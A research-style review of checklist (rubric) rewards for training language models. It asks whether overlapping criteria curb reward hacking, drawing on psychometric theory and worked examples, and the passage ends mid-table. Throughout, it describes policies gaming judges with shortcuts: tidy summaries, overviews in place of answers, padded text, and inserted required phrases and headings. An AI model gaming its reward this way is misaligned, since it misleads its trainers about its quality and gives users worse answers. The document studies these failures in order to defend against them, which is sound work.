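# Redundant, overlapping criteria as a defence against gaming checklist-based rewards

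## What is a checklist reward, and what does it mean to game one?

A checklist reward, which researchers usually call a rubric reward, scores a language model's answers during training. A second model, the judge, reads each answer against a written list of requirements and marks every item met or unmet. The marks add up to a score, which training pushes upward. Researchers took up the method in 2025 because it works on tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice or scientific explanation. They soon found that models also learn to game the reward by collecting marks without writing better answers. An obvious remedy is to check each requirement more than once, but this helps only if a trick that satisfies one item fails the next. Otherwise, the model earns extra marks for the same trick.

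Checklist rewards are used in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to one prompt, and each response gets a score. A small adjustment to the model's parameters then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of prompts, these adjustments steer the policy toward whatever earns a high score, which may not be what its designers intended.

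In mathematics and programming, a program can score an answer by checking whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. Such checks are hard to exploit, but as Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, they limit training to tasks whose outcomes a program can verify. No program can verify, for example, that a reply to a frightened parent is good. The common substitute was a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. A rubric lists, in readable items, the criteria that a reward model leaves implicit.

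Written standards had entered training before that. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the line back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that guided a model's feedback with one fixed set of principles. The two papers that set off the current work, both from July 2025, gave every prompt a list of its own. Gunjal and colleagues had a stronger model write 7 to 20 items per prompt for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from reference answers, and then trained a model of 7 billion parameters on the marks. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, their best variant beat a policy trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms. (In that variant the judge saw the whole list and gave one overall score. Adding up separate marks, their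 other variant, has since become the more common practice.)

The second paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), covered 130,000 everyday instructions. Each checklist item was a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The judge graded how well a response satisfied each item, and the weighted average of these grades determined which of two responses the policy was trained to prefer.

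### The reward, worked through

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write the usual reward as

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is the judge's verdict on it (1 for met, 0 for unmet), and both sums run over the whole rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, a rule known as additive aggregation. There are other rules, such as crediting a group of items only when all of them hold.

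Suppose a parent writes that a three-year-old has swallowed a button battery and seems fine. An invented rubric of five items, and four possible responses, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the parent to go to an emergency department now | 4 | met | unmet | met | unmet |
| 2. Warns against making the child vomit | 2 | met | met | met | unmet |
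| 3. Explains that a lodged battery can burn the gullet within hours | 2 | unmet | met | met | unmet |
| 4. Lists warning signs such as drooling | 1 | unmet | met | met | met |
| 5. Uses plain language | 1 | unmet | met | met | met |
| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Response A is curt and a little technical, but it tells the parent to take the child to hospital. Response B is fluent and informative, but it advises the parent to wait at home for symptoms. They receive equal rewards because the three less important items that only B meets (3, 4 and 5) together carry as much weight as the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and gives a real case. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on an additive medical rubric replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that prompt, one of which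 required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

Most of the experiments on rubric rewards turn the scores into training updates with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group, which are responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that response. In the battery example, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so C gets an advantage of +1.41, D gets −1.41, and A and B get zero. Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16.

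An item that every response in the group meets, or that none meets, doesn't affect the advantages, because it shifts all the rewards equally. Yang and colleagues prove that the denominator of the reward formula also drops out, because it is the same for the whole group. The policy therefore learns only from differences in weighted marks between responses in the group.

### Two routes to gaming

Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. A policy usually does this through a shortcut, an easy behaviour that satisfies criteria without the quality they are meant to check. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the content.

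*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to game a rubric. In the first, the judge marks an item as met when the response doesn't meet it. For example, a response to the battery question might mention that emergency departments often see such cases, and a careless judge might mark item 1 as met even though the response never tells the parent to go to one. In the second, the judge applies every item correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters. None of the five items forbids recommending a harmful home remedy, so a response could include one and still score 1.0.

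The two routes to gaming need different remedies and different tests. To test for the first, judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues have a panel of three stronger models re-score the same responses against the same rubric. They count a criterion as an overclaim when the training judge marks it met and the panel marks it unmet. To test for the second, gaps in the rubric, they have strong judges compare trained and untrained models with the rubric and again without it. A trained model that wins only when the judges have the rubric has probably exploited a gap. They found gaming by both routes, and the second persisted when a strong judge supplied the training reward.

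Some papers call the reference judge "gold", but it is another model with errors of its own. Developers train against weaker judges mainly because they are cheaper. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the reference judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge. To guard against the reference judge's errors, they look at whether the scores rise or fall over time. If the reference judge were merely harsher, its scores would be lower than the training judge's by a constant amount. They would not fall while the training judge's scores rose, although this could still happen if the reference judge's errors changed as the policy changed.

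### Kinds of overlap

Two criteria overlap when they check the same requirement. They can overlap in several ways, and the type of overlap affects whether a shortcut satisfies both.

An exact duplicate repeats another item word for word. Models that write rubrics produce these, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which merges lists written from several assigned roles, removes them. If the judge is consistent, two identical items with weights w₁ and w₂ receive the same verdict s and together contribute w₁s + w₂s = (w₁ + w₂)s, so adding a duplicate has the same effect as increasing the original item's weight.

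A near-duplicate restates an item in other words, so the same passage of the response meets both. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" as an example, and filters out a new item if at least 70% of its meaning is already in an existing one. *Many Voices, One Reward* keeps near-duplicates on purpose, because a point that several roles stress independently may be important. That is a reasonable argument for giving the point more weight, but it doesn't show that the extra item is any harder to fool.

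Overlapping criteria can badly distort a rubric's weights. Suppose the battery rubric gains a sixth item, "Tells the parent which symptoms to watch for", with a weight of 1. This restates item 4. Response A now scores 6/11 and response B scores 7/11. In GRPO, A's advantage moves from zero to −0.26 and B's to +0.09, so the update now favours the response that keeps the child at home. A near-duplicate of item 1 would have favoured A instead. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows the same effect with equal weights. Of two responses about longer hours, the less informative one scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

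A varied check tests the same requirement through a different kind of evidence. For item 1, it might read "Nothing in the response gives the parent a reason to wait at home". If a response mentions emergency departments in passing and then recommends waiting, a careless judge could pass it on item 1 but fail it on the varied check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* uses a similar method. When code could verify an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain letter at least three times, a small program tested it alongside the judge, and the item's grade was the average of the two results.

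With nested criteria, meeting one item guarantees meeting another. Yang and colleagues print a training rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One item requires the response to note that the condition is much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that states the same facts. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts such pairs as redundant but exempts prerequisites, such as "code compiles" and "passes tests". Those two are also nested, since code that passes its tests must have compiled, but the stricter item adds the requirement that the software works, while the stricter item in the elbow rubric adds a heading.

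Finally, some criteria tend to be met together even though neither restates the other. For example, a careful response to the parent will probably both warn against vomiting and list the warning signs. Correlated verdicts are therefore weak evidence of overlap. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They have a model make the smallest edit that turns a chosen criterion from unmet to met, or the reverse, then check which other verdicts change. If adding the warning about vomiting doesn't change the verdict on warning signs, the two items are separate. They built the method to compare machine-written rubrics with experts' rubrics, but the same logic applies to items within a single list.

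Aich and colleagues also propose a quick test for redundancy, which is to remove the item and ask whether anything changes besides the allocation of points. For near-duplicates, clearly nothing else does. Varied checks are harder to classify because the answer depends on which responses are being scored. On honest responses, the two versions of item 1 will nearly always agree, so either looks superfluous. They disagree on a response that names the hospital but advises waiting, which training against a careless judge might produce. A study of gaming has to count both near-duplicates and varied checks as overlap but report them separately.

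### Overlap is not coverage

A rubric's coverage is the share of what matters in a response that at least one criterion checks. Aich and colleagues list missing criteria and redundant criteria as separate faults, and a rubric can have both. For example, it might have thirty items on tone and none on dosage. Coverage and redundancy are easy to confuse because lengthening a rubric usually changes both. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained on only the items labelled essential scored 34.9% on a HealthBench subset, while one trained on full rubrics scored 37.2%. But the full rubrics also checked things that the essential items left out, so the gain is only weak evidence about the effect of overlap.

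In initial runs for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, policies sometimes gamed the checklist by writing a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, the paper added a catch-all item to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100, which required the response to address the request directly, stay on topic and suit the context. The item can look superfluous beside a list of specific requirements, but it was added to catch a failure that they had let through. Any protection it gives therefore comes from broader coverage rather than redundancy.

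To test whether overlapping criteria reduce gaming, leave it unchanged, or make it harder to see, a clean experiment would increase overlap while keeping coverage fixed. It would train the same policy on each of two rubrics, using the same judge. The first rubric would check each requirement once. The second would add near-duplicates or varied checks of the same requirements, dividing each requirement's original weight among its items. A reference judge and held-out criteria would then measure how much the reward overstated quality. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence has to come from experiments that vary something related.

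## Why would overlapping criteria be expected to resist gaming?

The hope that several imperfect checks will catch what one misses comes from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have measured traits that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty or intelligence, by asking many overlapping questions. Their theory gives good reason to expect overlap to help, and specifies fairly exactly when it stops helping. But they developed it to interpret the scores of people (and some laboratory animals), not the outputs of a model in training, so for rubrics it supports only an expectation that overlap will help.

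### One trait, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about honesty measures honesty, but also habits of answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with most statements or describing oneself favourably. If two honesty questionnaires agree, either honesty or these habits could explain the agreement, and a researcher with only one method can't tell which.

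They therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods that are as different as possible. Two measures of honesty that use different methods should then correlate more strongly than a measure of honesty and a measure of poise that use different methods. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than honesty and poise measured by the same method. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.)

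Few of the published data they collected met these conditions. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' own reliabilities of about 0.8. Yet the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Part of the gap arose because the word-association test was very unreliable, but the classmates also seem to have been rating something more like general approval. Psychologists call this a halo effect. A judge model could produce the same pattern if its score on each criterion in a rubric reflected how good the response seemed overall.

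A shared measurement method can raise correlations even when no one is flattering anyone. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at 0.48.

Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different methods validity, with a continuum in between. When a judge gives the same verdict on "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity", the agreement is close to pure reliability. Agreement between a criterion and a check that tests the same requirement in a different way is closer to validity, so it is better evidence that the response meets the requirement.

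In *Unobtrusive Measures*, Webb, Campbell and colleagues (1966) turned the same idea into a general strategy for social science. They objected mainly to researchers using interviews and questionnaires alone, and wanted them to combine methods with different weaknesses. One measure they described was floor wear. A Chicago museum had to replace the tiles around its hatching-chick exhibit every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years, which gave a rough measure of the exhibit's popularity. Tile wear can mislead, since the floor near an entrance wears out whatever is on show. But a visitor survey has different flaws, so if both methods pick the same exhibit, it is hard to attribute the result to the flaws of either.

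The argument depends on how different the criteria are, rather than how many there are. Webb and colleagues recommend giving more weight to measures that contain less irrelevant variation and are more independent of the other measures' biases. They quote a remark that anyone would believe dog tracks in the mud over a hundred witnesses who swear that no dog passed; the witnesses may all have the same reason to lie.

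The criteria in an ordinary rubric are less varied than they look, because one judge marks all of them by reading one text. Where full independence is impossible, Campbell and Fiske suggest varying the source of the data, the role of the observer or the scoring procedure. Rewording a criterion changes none of these. Asking the judge to look for a reason to wait at home, instead of an instruction to go to hospital, at least makes it check different parts of the response. A small program that tests an item alongside the judge, as in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, adds more independence because it doesn't process the response the way the judge does.

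### What averaging removes

The mathematical case for overlap rests on a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown both published in 1910. As Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, explains, they used it to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its two halves. In its general form, the reliability of the average of k items is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two items. To see where this comes from, give each item a variance of 1, of which a part r is common to all the items and the remaining 1 − r is separate error. Averaging k items leaves the common part at r, because it is the same in every item. The separate errors partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The common part's share of the total is r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges to the formula above.

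With r = 0.3, reliability is 0.30 for one item, 0.68 for five and 0.81 for ten. Weak items can therefore add up to a fairly dependable score, but with diminishing returns, since the first four extra items add 0.38 and the next five add only 0.13.

Redundancy in a rubric helps most when the judge's mistakes on different criteria are unrelated, because they then mostly cancel. Suppose ten criteria check in different ways whether a response tells the parent of a child who swallowed a button battery to go to an emergency department, and they equally share the weight that one criterion had before. A phrase that fools the judge on only one of them earns a tenth of that weight instead of all of it.

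The weak point is the common part. The formula treats whatever the items share as the thing worth measuring, but items can also share a mistake. Suppose that each item's variance is 0.3 trait, 0.1 a shortcut that affects every item alike, and 0.6 noise peculiar to the item. For a rubric, the trait is whether the response truly meets the requirement, and the shortcut might be a confident tone that inclines the judge to mark every version as met. Averaging shrinks only the noise, so the correlation between the average and the trait is

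√(0.3 / (0.4 + 0.6/k))

This can't exceed √(0.3/0.4), or 0.87, however large k becomes. The table gives results for several lengths. The last row is for ten items split into two sets of five, each open to a different, unrelated shortcut of the same size.

| Items averaged | Correlation with the trait | Correlation with the shortcut | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | – |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
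| 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10, with two different shortcuts | 0.86 | 0.25 with each | 0.84 |

Adding items of the same kind makes their average a better measure of the trait, but also of the shortcut, because averaging reduces the noise that partly hid both. The shortcut accounts for 10% of the variance of a single item and 22% of the variance of a ten-item average.

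Ten items with two different shortcuts do exactly as well as sixty items with one. If each of the ten had its own shortcut, the correlation with the trait would reach 0.90, because the shortcuts would be separate errors and cancel like the rest. The variances are invented, and a smaller shared shortcut would lower the correlation less. But any shared error limits the correlation, and only a different kind of item can raise that limit.

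The last column gives alpha, which researchers usually report as evidence that a set of items is reliable. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed that alpha is the average of the coefficients from every possible way of splitting a test in half. When the items have equal variances, as here, alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula applied to their average correlation. In the example, any two items correlate at 0.4, the sum of the trait and shortcut parts, so ten items have an alpha of 4/4.6, or 0.87. The trait contributes 0.65 of this and the shortcut 0.22, but no one could separate the two from the verdicts alone. Dividing the items between two shortcuts improves the measurement but lowers alpha, so a designer who chose the rubric with the higher alpha would pick the worse one.

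Alpha can also underestimate reliability. *Thanks coefficient alpha, we'll take it from here* (2018) points out that in many circumstances real tests violate alpha's assumptions in ways that cause this, for example when some items are more closely tied to the trait than others. A shared shortcut instead makes alpha too high, which is the error that matters for gaming.

### Items that agree too well

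Test designers have long known that the easiest way to raise Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a test's internal consistency, is to ask the same question again. Clark and Watson (1995), in *Constructing Validity*, give three example items for a social anxiety scale. One is "I often feel uncomfortable at parties", and the other two rephrase it. Nearly everyone who agrees with one will agree with the others, so using all three raises alpha but provides little more information than using any one of them.

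Repetition can also make a scale too narrow. Clark and Watson imagine two researchers who each want to measure negative mood in general. One asks people whether they feel scared, angry, guilty, sad and scornful. The other asks whether they feel scared, fearful, anxious, worried and nervous. The second list will have the higher alpha because its words are closer in meaning, but it measures fear and misses most of what the researcher wanted to measure. A rubric writer who keeps only the criteria that agree best with one another would make the same mistake.

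Jane Loevinger named this problem the attenuation paradox in 1954. Past a certain point, making a test more reliable stops making it more valid and can make it less so. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the idea to two papers of the 1940s. In one, Ledyard Tucker considered a test made of pass/fail items of equal difficulty. If each item became perfectly reliable, all the items would correlate perfectly, and anyone who passed one would pass them all. The only possible scores would be zero and full marks, so the test would not measure any differences among the people who passed or among those who failed.

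Rubric verdicts are also pass/fail, so the limiting case applies to them. If a rubric had ten near-duplicates of "tells the parent to go to an emergency department now", every response would earn either all of their weight or none of it. Varying the ten checks could separate a response that gives the instruction clearly from one that gives it and then undermines it.

Psychologists disagreed about how much the paradox mattered in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that Loevinger had used the wrong measure of validity. With a measure that allows for a curved relationship, the paradox shrinks but doesn't disappear, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it arose in real achievement and aptitude tests. Engelhard's follow-up, *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, reports that Tucker found it amazing that the best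 measurement came from items of low reliability, but still judged it safer for reliabilities to be too high than too low. That may be sound advice for an exam in which few items are near-copies, but it is less reassuring for a machine-written rubric, where near-copies take no effort to produce.

Clark and Watson advise keeping nearly all correlations between items between 0.15 and 0.50, with higher values for narrow traits than for broad ones, and not worrying about alpha once it reaches 0.80. They also warn that alpha rises with the number of items regardless of how closely they agree. Cortina calculates that an alpha of 0.80 requires an average correlation of 0.57 with three items but only 0.28 with ten. Cortina also built an 18-item scale from two unrelated sets of nine items, and its alpha was still 0.85. A long rubric could therefore look highly consistent even if its criteria checked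 several unrelated things.

Deleting every criterion that resembles another would be a mistake. *Self-report measures of subjective time* (2026) compares the wording of many questionnaires about how people experience time, and notes that instruments with similar meanings are not necessarily interchangeable for a given purpose. Two instruments can use much the same language and still cover different parts of a broad subject. A rubric filter that compares items by meaning, such as the one in *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, might discard "gives the parent no reason to wait at home" because it is about the same requirement as the instruction to go to hospital. The rubric would then lose a different way of checking that requirement.

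### Signs of quality, or parts of it?

The argument so far assumes that all the items measure one thing, and whether they do depends on how they relate to it. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, credit the sociologist H. M. Blalock with first distinguishing between these relationships in the 1960s, and date the distinction's rapid spread from a 1991 paper by Bollen and Lennox.

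Reflective indicators are effects of the trait. A person's financial literacy, for instance, influences their answers to each question on a financial quiz, so the answers should correlate, and one good question can replace another. Formative indicators are the parts or causes that make up the whole. Changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house all add to a person's exposure to stress, but they needn't occur together, and a list without divorce would measure something different. Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that removing a reflective indicator may reduce reliability somewhat, while removing a formative one can change what the score means. Kruasom also warns against inferring the type of indicator from correlations, since items may correlate only because they share wording or a method.

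A rubric contains both types of indicator, at different levels. The five requirements in the button-battery rubric are parts of a good answer. Warning against vomiting doesn't make a response's language plainer, and removing that warning from the list would change what full marks mean. The criteria that all check the same requirement are closer to reflective indicators. Apart from the judge's errors, the verdict on every criterion about going to hospital should depend on whether the response really sends the child there.

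The Spearman-Brown formula therefore applies to criteria within a requirement, which are meant to be interchangeable. Criteria for other requirements give no protection. In the earlier example, response B met everything except the instruction to go to hospital and scored 0.6. If the judge wrongly marks that item as met, the score rises to 1.0. The other four verdicts are correct, but they can't offset the error because they assess different requirements. A rubric with thirty criteria for thirty requirements is like thirty one-question tests. Cronbach made the related point that researchers should separate a test's distinct subtests before computing alpha.

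When a strong model is compared with a weak one, a general quality probably influences all the verdicts, since the stronger model will tend to meet more criteria of every kind. But GRPO compares responses that one policy wrote to one prompt, and those are more likely to differ in which requirements they meet than in overall ability.

Bollen and Bauldry divide formative indicators into those that make up a composite and those that cause the thing measured. A composite is an exact weighted sum of its components, with weights that the researcher is free to choose. An additive rubric reward is a composite, but the quality of a response isn't, because no list contains everything that affects it. When the indicators are causes, Bollen and Bauldry add a term to the equation for all the causes that the list leaves out. In a rubric, that term corresponds to the gaps in coverage, and adding overlap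 among the listed criteria doesn't reduce it.

Economists make similar errors with indices of things like health or institutional quality. In *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, Millimet and Paloyo (2026) argue that people are often wrong to assume that combining many proxies reduces measurement error. They also note that leaving a component out of a formative index is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Their proofs don't transfer to rewards, because they concern indices used as variables in regressions, but the point about omitted components does.

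### A respondent who wants a high score

All of these results assume that the person being measured isn't choosing answers to raise the score. Psychologists knew that people present themselves favourably. In one of the datasets that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, self-ratings were so bunched towards the favourable end of the scale that their range shrank, which helped to explain why they agreed less well with other people's ratings. But in the theory, such distortion is a fixed property of the people in the sample. In the worked example, the shortcut supplies a tenth of each item's variance because respondents happen to differ by that amount. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that respondents learn that the shortcut raises their scores and use it more. People often do learn this once jobs or money depend on a score, and a policy learns it directly through training.

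The same model gives a first idea of what changes. The average of k items equals the trait, plus the shared shortcut, plus the average of the separate errors. A trick that works on one item alone raises the average by 1/k of its effect on that item, so overlap makes it less profitable. A trick that works on all of them raises the average by its full effect, whether there is one item or a hundred. If such a trick is easier for the policy to find than a real improvement, training will favour it, and the correlation of 0.81 measured beforehand will no longer describe the responses that the policy writes. (How error behaves under this kind of search is a separate problem from how it behaves in a fixed sample.)

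Webb and colleagues partly avoided the difficulty by preferring measures that need no cooperation from the people studied. For example, wear on floor tiles can indicate how popular a museum exhibit is, and visitors don't wear out the tiles to influence the result. A criterion in a training rubric can't be unobtrusive in this way, because its scores help determine the training updates, and the policy adapts to it. Held-out criteria come closer, since the policy isn't rewarded for meeting them. They lose some of that advantage if they overlap so closely with the training criteria that the same shortcut satisfies both.

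## How much do the criteria in training rubrics overlap?

According to measurement theory, checks should differ from one another. Training rubrics contain some checks that do, but much of their overlap comes from criteria that restate each other. Yang and colleagues print two rubrics in full from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. Each has 16 criteria, which is short for the collection. Its medical rubrics average about 30, and some have as many as 67.

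### Two printed rubrics

One rubric is for a puzzle about the probability that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. Only 2, 4 and 6 qualify, so the answer is 1/2. Three criteria cover the final step: dividing favourable outcomes by total outcomes, using that formula to get a number, and giving 1/2 as the result. A fourth requires the calculation in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, with the fraction shown before and after simplification, and a fifth requires the right counts, three and six. A response can arguably meet all five with the single line P = 3/6 = 1/2.

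The same rubric also has a more useful overlap. Because 5 is odd, a response that ignores the multiple-of-5 condition still finds 2, 4 and 6, and so gets the correct answer of 1/2. It would fail the criterion that requires it to name 5 as the only multiple of 5. That criterion and the final answer both test whether the response addresses the question as written, but they use different evidence, as varied checks should.

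The other rubric is for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, the partial dislocation described earlier. Its 16 criteria fall into five groups.

| Subject of the group | Criteria | Wording or layout that some of them require |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the condition and main age range | 4 | Two medical names, each used at least twice |
| Wider age range | 3 | The peak ages in a separate sentence; both ends of the range in one sentence |
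| Upper age limit | 3 | A section with a set title |
| Brevity and focus | 2 | None |
| Anatomical causes | 4 | A numbered list of at least three factors; the exact phrase "ligament laxity" |

Six of the 16 criteria prescribe wording or layout for something that a plainer criterion already covers. Suppose a response names the condition once by its medical name, then gives the main age range, the peak, the wider range and the ages at which it becomes rare, all in two sentences. This response answers the question completely but meets only eight criteria. Of the other eight, five prescribe wording or layout, and three require anatomy that the question didn't mention. With equal weights the response would score 0.5, and the easiest way to raise the score would be to insert the required phrases, heading and list. Two criteria favour brevity and so discourage these additions, but the others easily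 outnumber them.

### Why generators repeat themselves, and how they filter

A model that has to write more criteria tends to rephrase the ones it already has. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching for facts, while a second model wrote criteria for each step and scored the step against them. They raised the number of criteria per step from one to nine and grouped the criteria by meaning. Nine criteria covered only about three themes. Most of the repetition was paraphrase. In one step, for example, seven differently worded criteria all scored the same theme. Exact copies were rare, although in another step all seven criteria were identical.

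Tian and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases act as a form of weighting, but the extra criteria brought no clear benefit. The trained model answered 41.0% of questions correctly with one criterion per step, 42.8% with three, 40.6% with seven and 42.4% with nine. The test had 500 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Many pipelines routinely filter out repeated criteria. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, describe Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones and discards any that are redundant or misaligned. They use a similar filter in their own system, which compares two pieces of code criterion by criterion. When the two tie on a criterion, a model splits it into at most two narrower ones, and further checks remove any that duplicate or contradict the existing list. Splitting is meant to find a difference that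 the broad criterion missed, and a restatement would probably tie again. For tasks that combine images and text, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, instead have several models propose criteria independently, then merge the proposals into one checklist in a second stage.

Others remove overlap to measure better or to save work. Aich and colleagues draw on research into questionnaires, which treats rephrased near-duplicates as a fault in a questionnaire's content. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had an experienced consultant cut a draft rubric to five criteria, partly so that human graders wouldn't have to make the same judgement twice. The draft had seven general criteria, plus extra ones for each type of task. These reasons are sensible but have little to do with gaming,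 which Aich and colleagues list as a separate fault called hackability.

### Comparing the text

The easiest way to measure overlap is to compare the text of the criteria, which requires no responses. A language model converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. Yang and colleagues formed the groups in the table above by linking criteria with a similarity of at least 0.62. In an earlier trial at 0.60, the criteria in many groups shared only a broad topic, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off.

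Aich and colleagues' redundancy score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs of criteria whose similarity is at least 0.8. They tested it by planting faults in 60 expert-written rubrics. The score responded to planted redundancy but not to any of the seven other kinds of fault, such as vague language or missing criteria. It is less informative about how much redundancy a rubric contains, because it averages only the pairs that reach the cut-off. A rubric with one pair at 0.9 gets the same score as a rubric with twenty such pairs.

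Text similarity shows what criteria are about, which isn't always what satisfies them. In the elbow rubric, two criteria require the peak age of 2 to 3 years, but the program put them in different groups. In the die rubric, the LaTeX criterion isn't in any group, even though the line that satisfies it also satisfies the three criteria about the formula.

### Comparing the verdicts

Verdicts give more direct evidence. If two criteria nearly always receive the same verdict on different responses to one prompt, they may be checking the same thing. For met/unmet verdicts, the usual measure is the phi coefficient:

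φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of responses that meet both criteria, b the number that meet only the first, c the number that meet only the second, and d the number that meet neither.

Phi can be low even when the overlap is complete. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses say that nursemaid's elbow is very rare after age 7, but only three of them put this under the required title. Any response that meets the stricter criterion must also meet the plainer one. But φ is only 0.12 (a = 3, b = 12, c = 0, d = 1), because one criterion is much harder to meet than the other. Rubrics that pair plain criteria with stricter versions can therefore look less redundant than they are.

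Phi is also undefined when every response gets the same verdict on a criterion, which happens often. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of rubrics with three policies. Depending on the rubric set and policy, between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria had the same verdict on every response in a group. If a policy has learned a shortcut that every response uses, the criteria that the shortcut satisfies will always be met, and phi can't reveal the connection between them.

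Pooling responses to different prompts avoids this problem but creates another. In Asthana and colleagues' benchmark, experts scored 210 responses from three AI research agents to 70 consulting tasks, giving each response 0 to 3 for data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format. Although the five criteria were meant to be separate, the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the combined score from five criteria with that mean correlation would have a reliability of about 0.88. Asthana and colleagues suspect that the criteria measure two or three underlying qualities rather than five.

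Even so, the criteria aren't interchangeable. Data integrity and execution precision had the highest correlation, at 0.74. But in 12 responses that passed at least 80% of the task's pass/fail checks, exactly one criterion scored below 2. It was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three, and never analytical rigour or relevance. Merging data integrity and execution precision could have hidden nine of these 12 failures, because a good score on one could have offset a low score on the other.

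The benchmark evaluates finished systems and doesn't supply a training reward. Its correlations also combine differences between agents, tasks and responses, so they probably overstate the correlation within a GRPO group. Yazdani and colleagues measured that correlation more directly, using 48 responses per prompt, and found averages of only 0.04 to 0.12.

### What remains after accounting for quality

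Two criteria can correlate simply because better responses tend to meet both. To allow for this, Yazdani and colleagues borrow a model from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each response i a quality z_i, and each criterion j a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, which determines how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that response i meets criterion j is

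P_ij = Φ(a_j(z_i − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model assumes that once quality is known, the verdict on one criterion carries no further information about the verdict on another. Restatements should break this assumption, because they will agree more often than the response's overall quality would predict.

Yazdani and colleagues checked the assumption in two ways. First, they measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one verdict reduces uncertainty about another, and estimated how much of it the fitted quality explains. Then, for each pair of criteria, they estimated quality from all the other criteria and tested whether the pair's verdicts still agreed more than expected. For comparison, they ran the same test on simulated verdicts that satisfied the assumption exactly. The last two columns below cover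 only the pairs with the most similar wording.

| Rubrics | Average correlation | Mutual information explained by quality | Similar pairs with leftover agreement | Same, in simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 0.04 | 72.8% | 23.5% | 11.6% |
| RubricHub, science | 0.09 | 76.4% | 20.2% | 12.2% |
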